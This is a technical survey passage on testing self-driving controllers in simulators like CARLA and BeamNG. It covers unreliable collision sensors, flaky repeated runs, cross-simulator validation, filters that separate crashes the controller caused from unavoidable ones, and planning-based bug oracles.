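In *ICSFuzz*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched for collisions that CARLA's collision sensor fails to register. To detect them without relying on the sensor, they calculated how much the bounding boxes of the car and the object overlapped. A bounding box is the smallest box that encloses an object. If the overlap reached a threshold and the sensor registered nothing, they recorded an ignored collision.

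Their search starts from situations in which a collision is certain, such as a car at 20 metres per second behind another at 10. It then changes the angle, speed and distance in small steps and checks each new run. Once enough runs no longer contain a collision, it moves on. In 36 hours, this method found 473 ignored collisions of ten types, while DriveFuzz with the same overlap check found 12, of three types. Many of the ignored collisions were light scrapes, but in three of the ten types the car could knock down a cyclist or a pedestrian, and in another it sent a bicycle flying.

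Overlapping bounding boxes don't prove contact, because the corners of a box around a cyclist are mostly empty. However, CARLA's developers confirmed that all the reported cases were bugs and fixed some of them quickly. The figure of 473 doesn't show how many collisions an ordinary test misses, because the search was designed to find the sensor's weak spots. DriveFuzz's 12 in 36 hours is probably a better guide, because that tool searches for bad driving.

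A sensor can also overcount. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran one scenario ten times, and a bug made the car drive straight through a street barrier every time. The runs looked the same, but CARLA logged between zero and five collisions per run. The researchers suspect a fault in the old version they used (0.9.10.1), whose sensor could register several collisions in a single frame. Counting runs with at least one collision, instead of sensor events, would remove the difference between one and five, but it would still miss the runs in which the sensor logged none.

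### When repeated runs disagree

Software testers call a test flaky if it can pass and fail without any change to the test or the program. Amini and colleagues define two forms of flakiness for driving tests. They run a test n times and obtain scores f₁, …, fₙ, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle. The soft flakiness is the spread of the scores:

SF = max(f₁, …, fₙ) − min(f₁, …, fₙ)

The test is hard flaky if its verdict changes between runs, meaning that at least one score is above the pass threshold and at least one is at or below it. If three runs give smallest distances of 0, 0.8 and 1.2 metres, the soft flakiness is 1.2 metres. With a threshold of zero, the test is also hard flaky, because the car hit something only in the first run.

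Amini and colleagues measured both forms of flakiness in five combinations of simulator and driving system. Three used the CARLA simulator, with a classical feedback controller, a modular system called Pylot, and an end-to-end learned system called Transfuser. The other two used the BeamNG simulator, one with its built-in driver and one with the set-up from the SBFT tool competition, in which programs compete to generate difficult roads for a lane-keeping car. Depending on the combination, 4% to 68% of random tests had notably different scores when repeated, and 1% to 74% changed verdict. The second range can reach higher because even a small difference in score can cross a threshold. The competition set-up, which checks only lane keeping, had the fewest flaky tests. Pylot had considerably fewer than Transfuser.

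Some of the disagreements between repeated runs look like simulator errors. In one repeat of an otherwise uneventful test, the car swerved off the road for no visible reason, entered a parking lot and hit a building. In other cases, both runs seem realistic. In one such test, the car stopped in time behind a cyclist in the first run but hit the cyclist in the second.

Osikowicz and colleagues cut the routes of a CARLA benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran the learned driving system TransFuser++ ten times on each. In 40 scenarios (31.3%), the number of violations of some type differed between runs. This measure is broader than a change between pass and fail, since a car that runs one red light in the first run and two in the second fails both times. The variation was mostly in collisions with other vehicles, whose count had an average standard deviation of 0.30 across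 the 40 scenarios, compared with 0.03 for red-light violations and zero for collisions with pedestrians.

In one scenario, a car driven by TransFuser++ approached a four-way stop as a red car arrived from another side. In some runs the two cars blocked each other, in some the TransFuser++ car got through safely, in some it hit the red car, and in some it first got stuck and then hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. TransFuser++ had fixed weights and its randomness was controlled, so the researchers attribute the differences to the simulator. They suspect that tiny changes in the vehicles' positions grew into different outcomes.

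Repeated runs of the same simulated test can give different results for several reasons. A simulator runs many tasks in parallel, and their order can vary. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Some programs schedule events by real time instead of simulated time, which makes the result depend on the machine's speed. The CARLA simulator also relies on a game engine, and game engine developers may prioritize fast graphics over exact repeatability.

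### Fixed seeds and repeated runs

The easiest remedy is to fix the random seed, which plays the same role as the key in Betten and colleagues' test cases. This works if the simulator has no other source of variation. Osikowicz and colleagues used MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. Once they had made sure that the environment restarted properly between scenarios, they ran 200 scenarios ten times each, and every vehicle followed exactly the same path in all ten runs. But the MetaDrive scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists. CARLA has both, and according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), its pedestrians move randomly even with the same seed. Mazouni and Gotlieb had a similar problem with vehicles turning at CARLA's intersections.

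*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) separates randomness in an algorithm, which a seed can control, from variation in the infrastructure that runs it, which remains even when the seed is fixed.

Repeating each test is a more general remedy, but the tester then needs a rule for combining the verdicts. Suppose a test fails with probability p each time, independently. The chance of at least one failure in n runs is

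1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run of a test has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten runs fails is 65%. A tester who counts a crash if any run fails will probably count one here. A tester who requires more than half of the runs to fail will count a crash in about one of every 7,000 sets of ten runs, and a tester who requires all ten to fail will almost never count one.

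Amini and colleagues also compared random testing that ran each test once with a version that ran each test several times and kept the worst score. The second version found between 12 and 888 more failures, depending on the set-up. At least part of this increase follows from the same arithmetic, because extra runs give every flaky test more chances to fail. The increase is large enough that two papers could report very different failure counts for the same driving system just because one of them repeated its tests.

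Repeating simulator tests takes a lot of time. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment to measure how flaky the simulator is. At five minutes per run, that takes at least 25 hours. Running every test ten times in the main experiment as well would leave time for only a tenth as many test cases. CARLA often runs slower than real time, and *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* mentions a run that took more than two hours to simulate a few minutes of driving. Even ten repeats can miss a failure, since a test that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing all ten.

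Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run, so that a tester could repeat only the tests flagged as flaky. The classifiers reached F1 scores of 82% to 96% in three set-ups. The F1 score combines the share of flaky tests that were caught with the share of flagged tests that were flaky.

Some researchers discard flaky tests, as in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*. This makes the remaining verdicts more stable and is reasonable for building a clean set of training data, but it seems a poor choice for finding dangerous behaviour. A car that hits a cyclist in three runs out of ten has a serious problem, and discarding the test would hide it. Reporting the test as failing in 3 of 10 runs keeps that information.

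### A second simulator

Running a test in a second simulator can expose errors that the first simulator makes every time, which repeating the test in the first would miss. In an example from Sorokin and colleagues, a lane-keeping controller drives a 70-metre road with three bends. It stays in its lane in the Udacity simulator but leaves it in both BeamNG and Donkey.

The MultiSim method runs every road in two simulators during its search and favours roads on which the car fails by a similar amount in both. A sample of the failing roads was then rerun five times each in a third simulator, and a failure counted as confirmed only if the car left the lane in all five runs. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were confirmed, compared with 65% for an older method that searches in two simulators separately and then exchanges the results, and 47% for searches in a single simulator.

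The comparison is slightly uneven. Failures found in a single simulator had to recur in both of the others, while MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more. Some of MultiSim's advantage therefore comes from filtering earlier. The 47% is more striking, because it means that most of the sampled failures from single-simulator searches did not recur in both of the other simulators. Those searches also generally found more failures in total, so a plain count would have favoured the less reliable method.

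The result depends heavily on the pair of simulators. It also varies by controller. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of one controller's failures were confirmed, but only 25% of another's. The researchers call a confirmed failure "valid", although agreement between simulators doesn't show whether the test was fair or whether the controller caused the failure.

A second simulator at least doubles the number of runs per test. Some experiments also required two computers, because BeamNG needed Windows and Udacity would not run on the team's Windows machine. Generating the tests for the whole study took about 1,395 hours.

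SimFusion is meant to reduce the computation this takes by pairing a detailed simulator with a simple one that skips the sensors and gives the driving system the exact positions of obstacles. Sorokin and colleagues first ran 592 scenarios in both. The two simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and in 62.3% for another, FrenetiX. But nearly all of the agreement was on passes. Both simulators recorded a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios for each system. Of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, only about 7% failed in both for Autoware Mini, and about 4% for FrenetiX.

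SimFusion trains a classifier on such pairs to predict where the two simulators will agree, and it runs those scenarios only in the simple one. This cut the number of detailed simulations by 31% compared with a search that used only the detailed simulator, but collecting the training data for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. The method can also miss failures. When a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator was rerun in the detailed one, 20% failed in the emergency-braking scenario and 16% failed for FrenetiX. The detailed simulators used as the reference were CARLA and BeamNG, and each can give different verdicts on the same test.

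## Which crashes are the controller's fault

A simulator can correctly register a collision that wasn't the controller's fault. In *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a run passes only if the car ends close to its destination and never touches another vehicle. A car that is hit from behind while waiting at a red light fails this check.

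Sometimes the starting state makes a crash unavoidable. A car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the test puts a parked truck 30 metres ahead and blocks the other lanes, every controller will crash. In other cases another vehicle causes the impact. *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives the example of a car that loses control and drives into the tested one. The scene may also be physically implausible, as when a pedestrian appears out of nowhere a metre in front of the bumper.

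Testers can exclude many implausible scenes before running anything. Lu, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *DeepQTest*, restrict where their tool may place objects and feed the simulator recorded weather from San Francisco. The other two problems are harder to rule out in advance, and they are common. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, collected figures from earlier studies:

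| Source of the collisions | Collisions | Not the tested car's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts, other cars at constant speed | 1,109 | All |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| Random starts in the CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 25 (24%) |
| Other cars trained by reinforcement learning | 256 to 290 | 5.9% to 36.7% |

Different people judged these collisions, and the driving systems differed, so the table isn't a ranking of the tools. But a raw collision count could overstate the number of valid failures by a factor of four or more.

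Testers have tried three ways to separate crashes that are the controller's fault from the rest. They write rules about the other driver's conduct, search for an action that would have avoided the crash, or require a second controller to pass the same test.

### Rules about the other driver

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, test controllers on a simulated two-lane highway with one other car, the adversary. The adversary is a learned controller too, trained to cause collisions by changing lanes, speeding up and slowing down. A collision is invalid if any of the following happened before it:

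- **Unsafe cut-in:** the adversary moved into the lane ahead of the tested car, closer than a safe distance.
- **Unsafe braking:** the adversary was ahead in the same lane and braked when the gap was below the safe distance.
- **Rear hit:** the tested car was ahead in the same lane and the adversary accelerated behind it.

All other collisions are valid failures. The researchers based the rules on two-car situations in ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated vehicles, and calibrated them on 50 hand-labelled scenarios.

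As written, the rules can excuse the tested car too easily. They apply to the entire test run before the collision, so one unsafe manoeuvre by the adversary invalidates a later crash even if the tested car had fully recovered. The rear-hit rule also discards a collision in which the tested car cuts in much too close and the adversary then accelerates into it.

The rules can also be too strict, because they ignore the starting state. Suppose a run begins with the tested car 5 metres behind a car that is 10 metres per second slower. Braking at 5 m/s², the tested car needs a gap of 10 metres to match the other car's speed, so it will hit that car unless it can change lanes. None of the three rules applies, so the crash counts as valid.

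### The safe distance

Two of the rules depend on a formula for the safe distance. With braking strengths written as positive numbers, it is

d = ½ (v_f²/b_f − v_l²/b_l) + v_f·τ + d_min

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars, b_f and b_l are how hard they can brake, τ is the follower's reaction time, and d_min is a minimum gap. The first term is the difference between the two cars' braking distances. The second is how far the follower travels before it reacts.

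Suppose the leader drives at 20 metres per second and the follower at 25. Humeniuk and colleagues assume that both brake at 5 m/s², that the follower reacts in 0.2 seconds, and that the minimum gap is 5 metres. The follower needs 62.5 metres to stop and the leader needs 40, which gives

d = 22.5 + 25 × 0.2 + 5 = 32.5 metres

Under Humeniuk and colleagues' rule, a crash is invalid if the adversary cuts in 30 metres ahead, because the safe distance is longer than that. DeepCollision, an earlier tool from which they took the 5-metre gap, uses a reaction time of zero. This shortens the safe distance to 27.5 metres, so the same crash would be valid.

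The choice of 0.2 seconds is hard to justify precisely. Humeniuk and colleagues cite a market-research article that gives a reaction time of around 0.1 seconds for automated systems. At 0.1 seconds, the safe distance would be 30 metres. At 1.15 seconds, which a careful human might need to start braking, it would be 56.25 metres. A longer reaction time therefore shifts blame from the tested car to the adversary. If testers measured τ separately for each controller, controllers that react more slowly would have more of their crashes excused.

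The safe distance also affects which crashes the search finds, because the adversary's reward depends on it. A valid collision adds 30 points to the reward, while an invalid one subtracts 0.2 points for each metre the gap falls short of the safe distance. The cut-in at 30 metres would earn 30 points with a reaction time of zero but lose half a point with 0.2 seconds, so the two settings would train different adversaries.

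The best-known model of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. It also uses a safe distance to assign blame: if a car cuts in closer than that and a crash follows, the fault lies with the car that cut in. Humeniuk and colleagues take their sideways safe distance from a version of ISO 34502 that builds on this model, but their formula for following distance is more optimistic. Mobileye's model assumes that the follower may accelerate at a rate a until it reacts and then brake only moderately, while the leader brakes as hard as it can:

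d = v_f·τ + ½aτ² + (v_f + aτ)²/(2b_f) − v_l²/(2b_l)

With the same speeds, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking at 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader, the required distance is about 61 metres. A cut-in at 30 metres would leave less than half of that.

### Comparing methods by valid failures

Humeniuk and colleagues allowed each method 4,000 test executions and counted valid failures after removing near-duplicates. One method was a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates its most successful attempts. It fixes all the adversary's moves before the run starts, so the adversary can't react to the tested car. It still beat an earlier learned adversary that could react but was rewarded for every collision, valid or not.

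The researchers suspect that the earlier adversary did worse because its reward didn't favour valid failures. An adversary trained with a bonus only for valid failures beat the genetic algorithm. The full Dynasto method also replays this adversary's successful moves from different starting positions and speeds, and it found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the adversary alone.

The study doesn't report the total number of collisions, so the earlier adversary may have caused more of them than the genetic algorithm did. The scoring also favours methods that search using the same validity rules. That is reasonable if the rules describe the failures people care about, but an unrealistic safe distance would affect both the search and the score.

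### Searching for a way out

Another approach asks whether the tested car could have done anything to prevent the crash. Let x be a test case in which the controller crashed, and let A be a set of alternative ways to drive. The crash is avoidable if some alternative passes the same test:

there is an a in A with TC(exec(x, a)) = 0

Finding such an alternative proves that the crash was avoidable within the simulation. If the search finds none, the crash may still have been avoidable, because the search may have missed an alternative or A may be too small.

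*Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) studies an industrial path planner, a program that chooses where the car should go. The paper calls a collision avoidable if some other configuration of the planner prevents it. This definition needs no expert knowledge about driving.

One study compared two ways of searching for avoidable collisions. The first, which follows industrial practice, finds a collision and then looks for a configuration that avoids it. The second looks for both at the same time. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, including in some cases where the two-step search found none. The two-step search tended to converge on collisions so severe that no configuration could prevent them. Filtering after the search can therefore waste the whole search budget on crashes that the filter will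 reject.

In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) object that this definition assumes a sound planner with bad settings. The settings are weights that set how much the planner penalises things like harsh acceleration or dangerous situations. If the car crashes because its cameras missed a cyclist, changing the weights may not help, and the method could label a crash caused by a defect unavoidable. The definition also depends on one planner's design. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have no comparable settings to change.

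A wider set of alternatives avoids some of these problems. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) separate avoidable from unavoidable accidents to find defects specific to a planner. In *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues generate possible paths through a scenario and identify the safe ones available to the car from different moments onward.

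The starting moment matters because a controller can drive into a position where it can no longer avoid a crash. Suppose safe paths exist four seconds before an impact but not two seconds before. A check limited to the last two seconds would classify the crash as unavoidable, even though the controller could have prevented it by slowing down earlier.

### A cheap test of avoidability

Searching for alternatives takes many extra simulations, so some testers use a formula instead. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, sample the car's state during the last two seconds before a collision. They call the collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or more clear road ahead than

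v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

which is the distance needed to stop at 6.5 m/s², plus a margin. They describe the thresholds as heuristics and the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

Their comparison shows how much such a filter can change a ranking. They tested CARLA's built-in autopilot with three tools that control two other cars. PAFOT uses a genetic algorithm, ChatScene has a language model turn descriptions into scenarios, and their own Teach-to-Crash has one language model write scenarios while another advises it when progress stalls. With the autopilot's target speed at 48 miles per hour, the results were:

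| Tool | Runs with a collision | Collisions labelled avoidable | Avoidable collisions per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach-to-Crash | 90.5% | 80.3% | 72.5 |
| PAFOT | 80.5% | 30.8% | 24.7 |
| ChatScene | 75.7% | 78.7% | 59.5 |

PAFOT found more total collisions than ChatScene, but ChatScene found more than twice as many avoidable ones. At 60 miles per hour, however, PAFOT found more of both.

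Only 24% of ChatScene's collisions were avoidable at 60 miles per hour, compared with 79% at 48. The fixed two-second window may be part of the reason. Two seconds before hitting a stationary object, a car travelling at 60 miles per hour is 54 metres away, but the formula requires 57 metres, so the crash counts as unavoidable. At 48 miles per hour, the car is 43 metres away and the formula requires only 37, so the crash counts as avoidable. This can't explain the whole difference, since the other cars were usually moving.

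A bigger problem is that the rule doesn't depend on the direction of the impact. If another car hits the tested car from behind, the rule labels the collision avoidable because the road ahead is clear, even though braking would have made it worse. One of the three crashes that Ghazal and colleagues illustrate is a collision at the right rear.

### A careful driver as the standard

Tran and colleagues replace the search with a single reference driver, taken from a safety standard of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. In their scenarios, an oncoming car makes a U-turn or swerves around an obstacle into the tested car's path. The reference driver notices the danger when the other car enters the driver's side of the road or, for a swerve, the driver's lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to apply the brake. Deceleration then rises to 7.6 m/s²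 over 0.6 seconds. Tran and colleagues classify a scenario as avoidable if this driver avoids the collision.

In one U-turn scenario, the tested car drives at 20 kilometres per hour and the oncoming car at 10. The reference driver crashes if the U-turn begins when the cars are 15 metres apart, but not if they are 16 metres apart. The driver covers 6.4 metres during the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, so small changes to the assumed reaction time would move this boundary.

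Because the reference driver can only brake, a crash that steering would have prevented can be labeled "unavoidable," which favors the tested car. The "avoidable" label is more reliable, since it means braking alone was enough to prevent the collision.

Tran and colleagues then ran scenarios just on the avoidable side of the boundary, three times each. They tested the open-source driving system Autoware, a version of it with an added emergency brake, and six learned controllers. Collisions occurred in 176 of the 426 runs. Because the researchers chose difficult scenarios, the results don't estimate how often the systems crash in traffic, but they do show that many crashes caused by another car's sudden manoeuvre are still useful findings.

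The results also support the avoidability labels, since every scenario had at least one run without a collision, though no system avoided collisions in all of them. In the swerve scenarios at 14 kilometres per hour, a learned controller called LAV avoided a collision in all 18 runs, while the other five learned controllers collided in 89 of their 90 runs. The emergency brake, which triggers when a collision is less than two seconds away, eliminated all of Autoware's U-turn collisions.

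### A second controller

Kang and colleagues wanted a filter that would work for a walking robot as well as for a car. A test case in their CARLA experiments has 66 numbers, including the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles, and they considered it impractical to check whether each combination was feasible. They therefore trained or obtained a second controller q for each task, independent of the tested controller p. A crash is valid only if q passes the same test:

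O(x, p) = 1 and O(x, q) = 0

This rule also removes CARLA routes that are too long for any car to finish within the step limit, because the second controller fails them too.

Kang and colleagues chose the most reliable second controllers they could find. In random tests, these failed 0% of the time on MountainCar (compared with 1.1% for the tested controller), 0% on BipedalWalker (compared with 1.6%) and 2.5% on CARLA (compared with 7.2%).

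The rule discards every fault that the two controllers share. If neither has learned to stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus, the rule treats that test as impossible. This could happen fairly often, because controllers trained in the same simulator may have missed the same rare situations.

In random CARLA tests, the tested controller fails 7.2% of the time and the second controller 2.5%, so the filter discards at most 2.5/7.2, or 35%, of the tested controller's crashes. If the two controllers' failures were unrelated, it would discard only 2.5% of them. The actual share may have been low, since random testing later produced valid, unique crashes in 6.6% of CARLA runs, close to the 7.2% failure rate. These limits don't apply to a fuzzer, because it searches for difficult situations, where the second controller may also fail more often.

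Li and colleagues make a similar objection to reference controllers in general. A reference controller can fail a difficult but fair test, so that a crash on that test is wrongly left out of the count, and building one good enough to pass all such tests is as hard as building the driving system itself. Counting a crash if any of several different reference controllers passes the test would recover some of the lost faults but require more simulation.

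The crashes that remain aren't necessarily the controller's fault either. Suppose another car swerves without warning and hits the tested car. A second controller that drives more slowly may be 20 metres further back, and so pass the test without reacting to anything. Its pass shows that the crash was avoidable, but the tested controller may still have driven perfectly well. In a flaky simulator, the second controller can also pass by luck.

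### Tests that are too easy

Removing unfair failures still leaves undeserved passes in the results. Li and colleagues call it false rejection when a car fails a test that it couldn't have handled within its normal capabilities. They also warn of false acceptance, when a car passes without having to do anything.

One example is a car joining a main road as another car approaches. Both drive at the same constant speed, and they collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same moment. This requires their starting distances from that point to differ by no more than 10 metres. If a tester draws each distance at random between 0 and 100 metres, a car that ignores traffic will pass 81% of the tests.

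Li and colleagues want every test to require a change of speed, so that a car that keeps its speed will fail. Otherwise, thousands of easy passes can lower the failure rate and make a controller look safe without showing that it ever responded to another vehicle.

To avoid false rejection, they choose situations where the tested car has to give way. As long as the other vehicles obey the traffic rules, a collision is then normally the tested car's fault. A tester can make such a situation as hard as is fair by reducing the gaps or raising the other cars' speeds until a safe response is only just possible.

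Li and colleagues tested eight open driving systems and found that most of them could pass the hardest test but fail an easier one. Testers therefore can't skip the easier tests, even after finding the exact point at which tests become impossible to pass.

### Other people's mistakes

Li and colleagues argue that a crash shouldn't count against a car on a priority road if it hits another car that ran a stop sign. The usual objection is that real drivers run stop signs, and a safe controller should avoid crashes caused by their mistakes whenever it can. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes how Waymo tests for this, using conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action from its system. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it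 can do so without causing another.

The cut-in at 30 metres shows why this objection is strong. Suppose the adversary stays at 20 metres per second after cutting in, and the tested car continues at 25 without braking. The gap closes in six seconds. The tested car could avoid the collision by braking for one second at any time in the first five, yet Humeniuk and colleagues would discard the crash because the cut-in was 2.5 metres too close. Their safe distance is designed for a leader that brakes to a stop, but the adversary here never brakes.

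The filters can disagree about other crashes as well:

| Crash | Dynasto's rules | Search for an avoiding action | Second controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in 30 metres ahead and keeps its speed, and the tested car never brakes | Discard | Count | Count if the second controller brakes |
| A car ahead brakes from a safe distance, and neither controller reacts | Count | Count | Discard |
| The run starts too close to a slower car, with no free lane | Count | Discard | Discard |
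| An accelerating car hits the tested car from behind at a red light | Discard | Discard if there was nowhere to go | Discard if the second controller also stops there |

Avoidability seems the better standard for improving a controller, because an engineer can fix a failure to brake no matter who created the danger. Conduct matters more for deciding who is liable, or for stopping an adversary from raising its own score by ramming the tested car.

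Testers can keep every crash on the list, rather than delete those that one filter rejects, and record for each whether the other driver broke a rule, whether a search found a way to avoid the crash and whether a second controller passed. The six-second cut-in would then be listed as an avoidable crash that began with another driver's mistake.

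## Finding faults by comparing runs

Every avoidability check compares a crash with a run that could have happened instead. Researchers in AI planning, the study of how programs choose actions to reach a goal, define bugs with the same comparison. In *Debugging a Policy* (2022), Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues call a state a bug if the controller does worse from there than the best possible controller would.

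### The gap to the best possible controller

Let V(s, p) measure how well controller p does from state s, and let V*(s) be the best value any controller could achieve from s. Then s is a bug in p if

|V(s, p) − V*(s)| > 0

The tester chooses V. It can be the cost of reaching the goal, or 1 if the run avoids a crash and 0 if it doesn't. With the second choice, s is a bug if p crashes and some other controller would not.

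If a car starts too close to a parked truck to stop and the other lanes are full, every controller crashes. Both values are 0, so the gap is 0 and the crash is not a bug. If a lane is free, V*(s) is 1, so the same crash is a bug.

This distinction can greatly change a failure count. Steinmetz and colleagues tested learned controllers on standard planning puzzles, using random walks to generate the starting states. In Spanner, the controller failed from about 140 of 143 states on average, but none of the failures was a bug, because the walks had led to states with no solution. In Floortile, 4.6% of the failures were bugs. In six other puzzles, every state had a solution, so every failure was a bug.

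A bug state can come many steps before the mistake. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, give the example of a car that accelerates towards a wall. The state in which it turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug, because the run from there ends badly and didn't have to. One mistake can therefore produce dozens of bug states. Jain and colleagues call the mistake itself a "fault", which they define as a decision that can take the car from a state where some controller could guarantee safety to one where none could.

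Looking only for bad decisions misses some failures, because a controller can fail without making one. Steinmetz and colleagues describe two neighbouring states, each one step from the goal. Moving from either state to the other is harmless, because the goal is still one step away. A controller that always makes this move goes back and forth forever.

### Confirming a bug

To calculate V*(s), a tester has to solve the task perfectly from s. If that were practical, there would be little reason to train a controller. Testers therefore look for one alternative that does better than the controller, which proves that a gap exists without measuring all of it.

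Planning researchers have many ways to calculate optimistic limits. For example, no route can be shorter than a straight line. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that such limits don't help to confirm a bug. Suppose a robot takes a 50-metre route to a point 30 metres away. The shortest possible route could be 30 metres long, or walls could make it 50. Finding a 45-metre route would confirm the bug, because it would show that the robot could have taken a shorter route.

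One of their oracles tries every sequence of up to two actions and then lets the controller continue from the resulting state. If the controller now succeeds, the original state was a bug. This oracle confirmed 97.8% of the bugs among the failures in a transport puzzle, but only 19.8% in a puzzle about visiting every location. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) instead uses an ordinary search, independent of the controller and its reward, to check whether a task has a solution. The search requires a model of what each action does, and it can miss long solutions because its depth is limited.

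Checking safety can take much less computation than checking cost, because finding any safe alternative is enough. Jain and colleagues also try alternatives that differ from the controller in at most one decision per run. These searches often finish quickly, and if one succeeds, changing a single decision would make the controller safe from that state.

However, their definition of safety does not require the alternative to reach the goal. A car that stays parked counts as safe, so a small risk that any useful driver would take can count as a bug in the controller. The method also needs a formal model of every possible outcome of each action, so it suits planning problems better than a simulator like CARLA.

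### Easier versions of the same test

Software testers have another way to manage without a correct answer. If a function should always increase, then f(3) > f(5) proves that the program is wrong, even if nobody knows what either value should be. Such a rule about how two results should compare is a metamorphic relation. Gross and colleagues write it as

rᵢ(x, y) ⇒ rₒ(P(x), P(y))

which means that if inputs x and y are related in one way, the program's outputs must be related in another. Breaking a valid relation proves a fault, but keeping it doesn't prove that the program is correct.

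Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to controllers in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*. A controller that solves a test should also solve an easier version of it. They call a starting state t a relaxation of a starting state s if, for every way of driving from s, there is a way of driving from t that succeeds whenever the first one does.

Let C(s, p) be the probability that p crashes from s, and C*(s) the lowest probability that any controller could achieve. If p crashes more often from the easier state t, then

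C(t, p) > C(s, p) ≥ C*(s) ≥ C*(t)

The first inequality is the test result. The second holds because p can't beat the best controller, and the third holds because t is easier. So p does worse from t than the best controller would, which makes t a bug by Steinmetz and colleagues' definition. The tester can show this without calculating C*.

In Eniser and colleagues' Highway game, a car changes speed and lanes to get past traffic on a two-lane road. Removing a car ahead makes the test easier, since the controller could drive as before. To judge a test, the oracle adds a car in up to 500 ways. If the controller crashes less often in one of these harder versions, the oracle counts the original test as a bug.

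Highway is small enough that the exact number of bugs can be computed. The relaxation oracle found 553.2 bugs on average, compared with 588.7 for a perfect oracle. Eniser and colleagues also tested Lunar Lander, where lowering the ground gives the lander more time. At least half of the lander's failures were unavoidable, so an oracle that counted every crash would have reported at least twice as many bugs as there were.

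Eniser and colleagues also tried a relation between actions: the controller should not change its next action when the test becomes easier. With random events fixed, they found 40.3 of the 79.8 bugs in Highway with this relation, compared with 71.2 with the relation between outcomes. The relation between actions can also raise false alarms, because two different actions may both be fine.

A relaxation oracle misses any fault that affects both versions of a test. It finds no bugs in a controller that always crashes, because the controller never passes the harder version. Large changes to a test are also unlikely to reveal a fault, since the controller will probably pass a much easier test and fail a much harder one. Eniser and colleagues therefore make one small change at a time.

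The oracle still needs a crash rule for each run. If the rule doesn't count hovering as a crash, the lander can hover over both the original and the lowered ground without breaking the relation.

### Cart Pole with a smaller angle

Gross and colleagues used this method on Cart Pole, making a test easier by starting the pole closer to vertical. A bug would be, for example, a controller keeping the pole up for 500 steps from a 3-degree lean but dropping it from a 2-degree lean. They found more than 100 such bugs, typically with large or negative starting angles and positions.

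A smaller starting pole angle is easier to recover from if the cart is at rest in the middle of the track and the pole isn't moving, but it can be harder from other starting states. Suppose the cart is near the right end of the track and rolling right, with the pole leaning left. To catch the pole, the cart has to move left, which also takes it away from the end. If the pole starts upright instead, the cart first has to push further right to tip the pole left, and it may run out of track.

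The reported bugs may still be real. As Eniser and colleagues point out, when a task has no random events, a crash from t is a bug if any controller could have succeeded from t. A success from a harder state is one way to show that some controller could have. A reported bug is therefore a false alarm only if no controller could succeed from its starting state. Such states should be rare when the pole is nearly upright and the cart has room to move, so most of the 100 bugs are probably real. A tester could check by running a search or a second controller from each starting state, and every success would confirm a bug.

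Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, avoid relying on people's judgement of what is easier. They use a formal model of the task to calculate a number D(s, t), which is a guaranteed minimum for how much cheaper the best solution from t is than the best solution from s. If c(s) and c(t) are the controller's own costs, t is a bug when

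c(s) − c(t) < D(s, t)

Suppose D is 3 and the controller's solutions from s and t both cost 10. The best solution from t costs at most 7, so t is a bug even though the controller did no worse there than from s. The method also works when t may be harder than s. If D is −2, the best solution from t costs at most 2 more than the best from s. If the controller's solutions cost 10 from s and 15 from t, then t is a bug, because some solution from t costs at most 12.

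Eisenhut and colleagues found bugs much faster this way than with search-based oracles, and combining the two worked best in almost every case. But the guarantee depends on a complete planning model.

### Luck in a single run

Random events can break a relation even if the controller has done nothing wrong. If other cars join the road at random, the controller may pass the harder test because the road happened to stay clear.

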